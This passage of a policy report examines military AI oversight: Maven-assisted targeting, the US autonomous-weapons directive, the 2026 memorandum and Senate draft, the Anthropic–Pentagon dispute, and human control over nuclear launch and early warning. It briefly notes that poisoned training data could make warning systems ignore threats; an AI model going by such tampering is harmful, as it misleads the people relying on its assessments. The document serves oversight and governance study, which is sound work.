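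One case in Shabibi's article shows how hard the comparison is. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers and tore off the arm of a third, who gave his name as Barakat and said they were driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

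Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A person judged what the vehicle was doing there, and if Barakat's account is right, that judgment was mistaken. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. But if the vehicle had carried fighters, the same detection could have saved the raiding party, and reporters would probably never have heard of it.

A proper test would compare similar strikes planned with and without Maven, but this is getting harder because soon few headquarters will work without it. Maven has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Pentagon could still have separate teams review a random sample of past targets without seeing Maven's output, then compare their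 decisions and the original ones with what was later found at each site.

That requires the military to find out what it hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine decided. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis adds that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them.

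### Targeting errors and escalation

Both wars were already under way when people reviewed these targets. The United States and Israel chose to attack Iran, and their targets on the first day included its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom they deliberately killed. Maven helped them carry out that decision faster. No public evidence suggests that software misled either government into war, so the campaign is a poor guide to a crisis in which leaders on both sides hope to avoid war.

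A targeting error can widen a war, as when German bombs fell on London by mistake in 1940. It is hard to establish whether the strike on Minab did so, because it happened on the same day as Khamenei's death and hundreds of other attacks. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November that new military technology raises the risk of escalation and miscalculation. His country was at war with the leading user of that technology, so he had an interest in saying this, but many of the researchers cited earlier would agree with him.

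The clearer warning for political leaders is that they can mistake the speed and scale of strikes for progress towards victory, an error that no target reviewer could catch. Feldstein thinks leaders made this mistake in Iran. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets there was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Maven was built to find targets. A rising count of targets struck shows that it is doing so, but does not show a president whether the enemy is about to give in, even if every target was correct.

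## Rules that require human judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense's main rule on human judgment covers weapons but largely leaves out software such as Maven, which finds and ranks targets for people to approve. The rule, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version and requires the design of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

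The revision changed little. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, as calling the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements." Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-spotting test described earlier, also said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. It sets conditions that a weapon has to meet.

### What counts as appropriate judgment

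The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of a single weapon. Under this standard, people have to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and whether that use is lawful, but they need not control it manually or approve each shot.

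Suppose an officer launches a drone that will circle over a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attack any radar of a certain model. Under the directive, a model of equipment is too general to count as a target selected by the operator, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. It can still meet the standard because the officer exercises judgment before launch, by studying what is in the square and deciding how long the drone should search. The drone must stay within time and area limits that match the officer's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request further instructions.

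A judgment made before launch can go out of date. The two governments might agree to a ceasefire after the first hour, or the enemy might move a radar that serves its nuclear warning network into the square. The directive calls for clear procedures to deactivate a weapon's functions, but an operator can use them on a weapon in flight only while the communications link works. According to the Congressional Research Service, one expected use of autonomous weapons is in places where communications are poor or blocked.

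### Which weapons need senior approval

Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Three officials at the same level must approve it again before forces receive it. They verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A statute reproduced on ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was issued.

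Many systems do not need the review at all.

| System | Must allow appropriate human judgment | Must pass the directive's tests | Needs senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that only recommends targets | No | No | No |
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as missiles | Yes | Yes | No |
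| Other autonomous weapon that uses lethal force | Yes | Yes | Yes, twice, unless waived |

The exemption from review for supervised defensive weapons seems to cover Patriot and Aegis when they fire automatically at incoming missiles, a role in which Patriot has killed friendly airmen. It makes sense to let such weapons act quickly, but the review takes place years before any missile arrives, so the need for speed seems a weak reason to exempt them from it.

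The exemption for weapons with operator-selected targets covers machines that find, track, identify and rank potential targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The directive also requires "appropriate care" from the people who use a weapon, but it sets no minimum time or evidence for a decision, so an operator who accepts the machine's top suggestion after two seconds has still formally selected the target.

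The effect of the senior review is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review since 2012. It also reports that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether that had changed, a defence official declined to comment on individual weapons. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

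### Software that only gives advice

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that recommends targets for a person to approve appears to be excluded unless the department treats it as part of a weapon.

The directive requires senior officials to review the radar-hunting drone twice if engineers build target recognition into it, but requires no review of the same software when a headquarters uses it to propose 1,000 targets a day for officers to approve. The missiles fired at those targets need no senior review either, because an operator selected each target. Yet the headquarters could launch far more strikes based on the software's suggestions than the drone would.

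Other rules still apply to the headquarters. The law of war binds whoever orders a strike, and the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, are worded to cover more than weapons. They call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", tested within those uses, and for personnel who exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible. If the department enforced the principle on well-defined uses, it would address much of the misuse that CSET warned about. But the principles do not specify who must verify compliance before a headquarters starts using a program.

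*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes closing this gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update but also considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

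It is hard to decide where the broader definition stops. A strike may depend on maps, weather forecasts and translation software, and three senior officials cannot review all of them. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets. This would include Maven's target lists and exclude weather forecasts, but it would also exclude translation software, even though a bad translation can put a person on a target list.

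### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update of the directive. It argues for faster adoption of AI on the grounds that AI can protect US troops and make operations more precise, that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy", and that competitors are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight.

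The second of these claims is weak if it refers to the senior review of autonomous weapons. No weapon was known to have gone through that review by 2019, so it can hardly have delayed many, though developers may have avoided proposing weapons that would need it. The claim about competitors is a reason to adopt useful systems quickly, but a rival's careless use of AI does not make an untested US system more reliable.

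Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads at every level of the chain of command remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The clause does not mention mistaken targets, and the phrase "human judgment" appears nowhere in the memorandum. A separate clause requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving anything in advance.

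The defense secretary had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update. The directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policy of faster adoption, and the department must review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, said the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a fierce argument in Washington over whether the government had adequate safeguards.

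A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) listed further questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire. One question, which bears directly on escalation, was whether the department had assessed the possibility that adversaries might deliberately cause an incident with an autonomous weapon to turn host countries against US bases. An enemy who understood the weapon's targeting rules might be able to provoke such an incident, and human approval would help only if the approver suspected a trick.

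It is unconfirmed whether the department met the September deadline or what any new version changed, so the requirements described above are those of the 2023 text. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, so members of Congress should learn of a revision even if the public does not. Meanwhile, the department has continued to speed up. At the end of September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because the purchasing system was not keeping pace with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

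### The Senate committee's draft

Congress could put the standard into law so that a defense secretary could not change it alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in June 2026 in its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI.

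The draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for wording of this kind (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The new phrase is no more precise than the old one. The draft's detailed duties are more useful, and several address failures that earlier cases exposed.

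| Duty in the draft | Failure it could address | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by operators, with adequate monitoring data | The Vincennes's large screens did not show altitude | Whether the operator has time to read the data |
| A means to intervene or stop, and fail-safes for manual control | A Patriot launcher fired as soon as its crew made it ready | Whether the operator realises that something is wrong |
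| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Nobody outside the Pentagon knows what Maven contributed at Minab | Who may read the records |
| Realistic testing against adaptive enemies | Patriot's identification system had performed very poorly in exercises before the war | Whether testers have enough staff and money |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Accident records leave out most ordinary cases | How often the system worked correctly |

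Testing may be the weakest of these safeguards. The draft relied on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, and the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If each system still took the same work to test, a cut that size would reduce an office that could properly test 30 systems a year to testing 10. The other 20 would wait or reach the troops with less testing.

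The repository would be more informative if it also counted ordinary use. If two headquarters each report ten near misses, but one reviewed 1,000 recommendations and the other 10,000, the first has ten times the rate of near misses. A list of incidents alone would make them look equally safe. It could also make a headquarters that reported honestly look worse than one that hid its mistakes.

How much the draft would affect decision-support software depends on which systems it covers. Its sections deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so its scope is broader than the directive's. It also restricts the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

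On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated language based on its own draft and the bill the House passed in July. But the two chambers published separate versions that day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). It is not yet confirmed whether the human-judgment rules survived the negotiations.

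In the contents list of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading under procurement or research and testing mentions human judgment over force, records of target selection or AI incidents. One heading refers to a "test and evaluation repository", but it concerns the centre that manages test facilities and does not mention accidents. The Senate committee's rules could appear in a later part of the bill, since Congress often places policy on the use of forces outside those titles.

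### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that sell AI can also limit its use, but one attempt to do so led to a public dispute with the US Defense Department. In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association.

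Anthropic was willing to relax some of its terms but refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Trump then ordered federal agencies, on 27 February, to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth directed the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. A district court blocked them on 26 March, but an appeals court ruled against the company on 8 April, undoing that decision.

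Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and said that they might prove critical to national defence. He objected to using today's leading models, which he said are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The misuse he warned against is using a system for a task it cannot yet do well. A developer has useful evidence about reliability because it knows its model's failures better than most customers do.

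The department feared that a supplier might withhold approval for particular operations. Its concern grew after Anthropic reportedly asked how the military had used Claude. The June memorandum later addressed this concern by requiring that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system on which US forces depend. It also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The fear is reasonable, since a commander who loses a tool during a battle may be in greater danger than one who never had it, and a government, unlike a company, answers to voters and courts for its wars.

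A contract could partly address both concerns by setting the limits in advance and forbidding the supplier to change them during an operation, but this would not settle who should set them. Allowing "any lawful use" also leaves open whether the model is reliable, because a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it.

The department was not publicly known to be using Claude in autonomous weapons, but in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, staff used it through Maven to help generate targets for people to approve. The dispute also left out this important use, which fell under neither of Anthropic's two exceptions and apparently outside the directive.

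### International talks and a different kind of rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preventive ban on these weapons, which the United States does not support. US officials argue that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

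The group works by consensus, so a country that opposes binding rules can block them. States have agreed more easily on a non-binding text outside the talks. By November 2024, 58 had endorsed a US-sponsored political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

The UN talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so a treaty could leave the same gap for decision-support software as the US directive does. A clause on automation bias would help fill that gap if it also covered software that only gives advice. The experiments described earlier suggest that the clause should require specific measures. Neither an order to check the machine nor an on-screen prompt had a significant effect on student crews, yet a government could cite either as proof that it had tried to reduce the bias.

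Israel's requirement of an independent check, as its military describes it, applies to the analyst's decision, so it holds even when the software only gives advice. On paper, this fills the gap in the US directive. But one Lavender officer described 20-second reviews, which suggests that the rule did not ensure analysts had the time they needed.

### Whether approval can be more than a formality

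The main objection to all these rules is that a required approval can become a formality. The officer who described their role as a "stamp of approval" had still met the requirement that a person decide. Such an approval may even do harm if the staff who prepare a target list rely on the approver to check it.

Supporters of the duty often argue that it at least makes someone responsible. This has some value, since students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors in one experiment. But the person held responsible is not always the one who could have prevented the mistake. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer whose crews had followed their training. If an analyst must approve 480 targets in a shift, the commander who set that number has more control over the error rate than the analyst does, but a duty that covers only the final approval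 would not apply to the commander.

Lawmakers can make the duty to exercise human judgment specific enough to test. Records of refusals would allow one simple check. Suppose reviewers refused 1 per cent of a system's recommendations, but an audit finds that 10 per cent were wrong, as the Israeli military's sample suggested for Lavender's list. Even if every refusal was correct, the reviewers stopped only one error in ten. A high refusal rate would prove less, because the reviewers might have refused correct recommendations and approved wrong ones.

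A headquarters could measure its reviewers more directly by planting errors. It could add 50 false targets to its lists over a month, with a safeguard to remove any that a reviewer approved. If reviewers caught 10 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the approval step was not working. The planted targets would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and reviewers who knew about the test might look harder than usual.

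Rules could also set a minimum time for each review, which would in effect create a staffing requirement. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with five analysts could approve no more than 240 targets a day. Its commander would have to find more staff or strike fewer targets, because the rule would not allow faster reviews.

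The same minimum would be disastrous for a ship with seconds to stop a missile, so the US government has a fair point about keeping "appropriate" flexible. But the standard can vary between tasks and still be specific for each one. The department could set one standard for missile defence and another for planned strikes on buildings, and publish at least the general form of both.

Even a well-enforced rule of this kind would mainly catch misidentified targets and would do little to prevent the inadvertent escalation that a strike on a correctly identified target can cause. None of the duties in the Senate draft, as the Arms Control Association describes them, requires anyone to consider how the other government would interpret a strike. For targets close to an adversary's nuclear forces or leadership, the approval record could name the person who considered the risk of escalation, ideally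 someone outside the targeting staff with the authority to delay the strike.

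## Rules that keep people in control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only the final decision, while others also cover the warnings and advice that inform it.

### The commitments from 2022 to 2025

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop in similar words. The word "informing" makes the promise broad, because satellite warnings and generals' advice both inform a president's decision. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

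In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media (2024). On 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement added China's commitment, but it applies only to the decision to use the weapons.

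In the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this to the position of Biden and Xi. However, the clause mainly protects the human role after a president has decided, when officers check the order and carry it out.

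*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the provision, says it "ensures" that final authorisation stays with a human, while allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. That claim is stronger than the wording supports, because the clause uses the word "should". The section's official title, recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, also calls it a "sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without binding force.

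On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly addressed the subject in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which a state detects attacks, plans its response and sends orders. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over this whole network. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

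The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, although the preamble cites their promises of human control.

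Nobody outside a nuclear-armed state can verify whether it keeps any of these promises. Governments hide their command networks because an enemy who understood one could attack it. The UN resolution asks them only to inform other states voluntarily, and without prejudice to national security. Even an inspector who watched a person give the order inside the command centre could not tell whether that person had questioned the software's assessment.

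Leaders still have a strong reason of their own to keep the decision to launch in human hands, because few would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. They do not have the same reason to keep people in control of earlier steps, such as detecting an attack. A leader who fears a surprise attack wants faster warnings and may accept more automation to get them.

### Russia's position

Russia explained its opposition in a committee debate before the vote. According to the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript, its delegate said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such talks and should discuss AI together with the wider military balance. The delegate called the resolution premature because governments did not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant.

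The point about definitions has some merit. Switzerland voted for the resolution but said that it did not address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Yet Biden and Xi made a joint statement without settling the definitions, and Russia could at least publish its own statement. Russia is not known to have made a comparable promise or to have changed its position in 2026.

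On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, warning that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. The call came only from countries without nuclear weapons. All nine states that have or are believed to have them boycotted the conference, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

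### From a sensor to a launch order

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take much less. A government that wanted to respond before the missile landed would have to complete roughly five steps in that time.

1. **Warning:** satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radar picks up the missiles several minutes later. AI may decide which signals to show to an operator.
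2. **Assessment:** officers judge whether the missiles are real, where they are heading and whether they are an attack. AI may combine the data and attach a level of confidence.
3. **Options:** staff present possible responses, most of them prepared in peacetime. AI may help to choose targets or predict how the enemy would react.
4. **Conference:** the leader talks to commanders and advisers, who may all be looking at the same AI-generated summary. A US president can ask for advice but does not need anyone's consent.
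5. **Order:** the leader decides, and officers confirm that the order is genuine and send it to the crews.

The commitments cover these steps unevenly.

| Commitment | Warning, assessment and options | Leader's decision | Carrying out the order | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statements, 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" | Political promise |
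| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Political promise |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Not mentioned | Takes for granted that the president decides | Yes | Statement of US policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Non-binding |

A president could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made and still order retaliation because software mistook a scientific rocket for a nuclear missile and officers accepted its assessment, since a human would have made the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes the same objection to rules that focus on the human in the loop, arguing that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

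### A launch ban and a targeting ban

Two US proposals from June 2026 would restrict AI in the launch and targeting of nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill that would ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text does not include a targeting ban.

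The ban on AI launch decisions is clear and would be stronger than the 2025 provision because it is categorical. But it forbids something the United States has already said it will not do, and it would not apply if software drew up three strike plans and a president chose one.

A targeting ban could apply to that case. It would also address a danger that arises before any launch. A state whose rival uses AI to hunt for its mobile missiles may fear losing them and be tempted to use them early, much as Posen feared Soviet leaders would. But a broad ban could stop planners from using AI to notice that a map is outdated or estimate how far radioactive fallout would spread. The ban's effect would depend largely on whether "targeting" meant only choosing what to destroy or included every calculation behind a strike plan.

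Neither idea deals with early-warning systems. These systems don't choose targets or decide to launch, but a false report of an attack could lead a president to do both.

### The case for AI in early warning

Warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could sort satellite and radar data faster than analysts can, spot connections they would miss, and compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. AI could also recognise unusual readings from a broken sensor, which would be valuable because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks.

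Faster processing could give a leader more time to decide. Suppose a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, forces need 10 minutes to respond before it lands, and staff take 12 minutes to detect the missile, assess it and brief the leader. The leader then has 8 minutes to decide. If AI cut the staff's work to 7 minutes, the leader would have 13. The missile's flight time sets the deadline, so impatient staff cannot move it forward, as they could in a slower crisis.

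Mennesson and Harjani expect rapid AI output to leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy. This could happen if advisers began to expect a leader to answer as quickly as the software. But slower software would not give the leader more time, so the better remedy is to reserve the time AI saves for deliberation.

### False alarms and shared errors

Detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat. Agahi points out that this judgment requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Agahi also cites the strike on the school in Minab, but AI's part in it remains unproven, which makes this a weaker argument than the one about testing.

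Missile tests and space launches give developers plenty of data on real rockets, but nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would need it to detect about 300 in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is roughly 0.05. They can simulate 300 attacks, but the result applies to a real attack only if the simulations resemble it. A filter that rejects false tracks can also reject a real missile, so making it stricter reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

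An enemy could also tamper with the data. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch. Mennesson and Harjani add that poisoned training data could make a system ignore particular threats.

Combining all the sensors in one AI system creates a less obvious risk, because a shared error can make them appear to agree. In the earlier false-alarm example, a second, independent sensor raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Now suppose that software merges the two data streams and that such an error occurs in one false alarm out of ten. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real then falls to about 9 per cent, though the president would still see the same two confirmations on the screen.

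Slovic and Lin (2026) focus more on the people using AI, arguing in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Switzerland, by contrast, warned that the UN resolution might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Officers, advisers and a leader would normally stand between the error and a launch, but they are a good safeguard only if they have grounds to doubt a false warning.

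### What a leader would need to know

A leader with eight minutes cannot examine the software, but could ask a few questions that might expose a false warning.

- **Are the confirmations independent?** The leader needs to know whether a satellite and a radar each detected the missiles, or whether one program produced both reports.
- **What does the percentage mean?** It could be the system's detection rate or the chance that this alarm is real.
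- **What else could explain the signal?** Possibilities include a missile test, a space launch, a broken sensor and a recent software update.
- **Does the attack make sense?** Petrov doubted his warning partly because it showed only five missiles.
- **What would waiting cost?** A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can still retaliate after the missiles land, so it has less reason to act on a warning alone.

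Officers could not work out most of the answers during the crisis, so they would need to know beforehand which sensors share software and how the system behaves when one fails. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent checks for ways its weapons could be used by accident, through misunderstanding or without authority. It wants these reviews to cover AI, partly because few people who build advanced models understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A government can do this without showing its command network to a rival.

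Governments could also make their promises more specific. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For example, states could commit to keeping satellite and radar warnings separate until a person has looked at both. Rivals could not verify this, but each state would have a reason to comply because the separation would protect it from its own false alarms.

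## Training and doctrine: what is required and what is proposed

Officers can't tell a leader during a crisis which sensors share software or how often an alarm is false unless they learned it beforehand. Governments have promised to train them, but most of the promises don't specify what a course must contain or whether anyone has to pass it.

### What governments already require

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should teach them what a system can and cannot do, so that they can judge when to use it and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration's definition of military AI includes decision-support systems, which the US directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. But the declaration is not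 binding and sets no minimum content or test for the training, so a government could claim to comply after providing very little.

The US Department of Defense's 2020 AI education strategy divides personnel into six groups, according to whether they lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI. Senior leaders lead it, for example, engineers create it, and most operators and analysts employ it. The division is sensible because the groups need different training, but some people belong to more than one. A general who sets AI policy also employs AI when approving a target from a list it generated, and a course on strategy will not prepare the general to make that decision.

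The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an AI for National Security Curriculum. The curriculum is meant to teach relevant personnel to use AI according to official guidance and to keep up with the capabilities and limitations of the newest models. This provision does not mention automation bias or require an exam, and it appears in a section on building capacity for AI adoption. A course meant to speed adoption may increase people's trust in AI without teaching them when to distrust it, which is necessary to prevent misuse.

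The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires AI models to be assessed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that section 1533 provides for a team to develop a standard assessment framework. The section does not require the department to train the people who rely on the models.

### What has been delivered

On 7 December, two months after the deadline for the White House curriculum, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was still working on some "very basic" requirements. It is unclear whether these are part of the curriculum, and there is no confirmation that the curriculum is finished.

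Parts of the armed forces already run their own AI courses. The Marine Corps' Basic AI Course takes about 45 minutes online, FedScoop reports. In February, Army War College faculty taught a two-day course to Pennsylvania National Guard soldiers and civilian staff. It covered where AI can responsibly improve planning and staff work (Smith (2026), *AI education enhances workforce productivity*). The Air Force plans a baseline of AI literacy for all personnel, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce*. The Pentagon has made AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for cybersecurity staff (Vincent (2026), *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

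These courses may be useful, but 45 minutes is barely enough to explain what AI is. It leaves no time to practise with a targeting system that makes mistakes. The nine-country aircraft test suggested that people with a little knowledge of AI may rely on it more than novices do.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that responsibility for this work is divided. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the department's chief digital and AI officer provides guidance and services such as training, while the military services and defence agencies carry out the policy on responsible AI, which has 64 lines of effort. The GAO recommended that the officer define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum that is supposed to resolve problems, and address the shortage of staff, with only three of ten posts filled.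 So few people could hardly check whether thousands of headquarters teach a course well, even if they could write one.

### Japan, Britain and India

Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy warns of errors and biases. It says AI will assist commanders, but humans must stay involved because AI only supports their judgment. The Japanese air force has separately stressed education in AI literacy. Like most such policies, the ministry's says little about political leaders who decide whether to go to war.

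Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI, applies to military AI generally, not just to weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. Britain also has an older tradition of teaching staff to challenge assumptions. The defence ministry's handbook *The Good Operation* (2018), written after the Iraq inquiry, says that anyone can challenge a plan and explains how to do it reasonably. Another ministry handbook covers red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. The methods in both handbooks could be applied to advice from AI, though neither was written mainly for that purpose.

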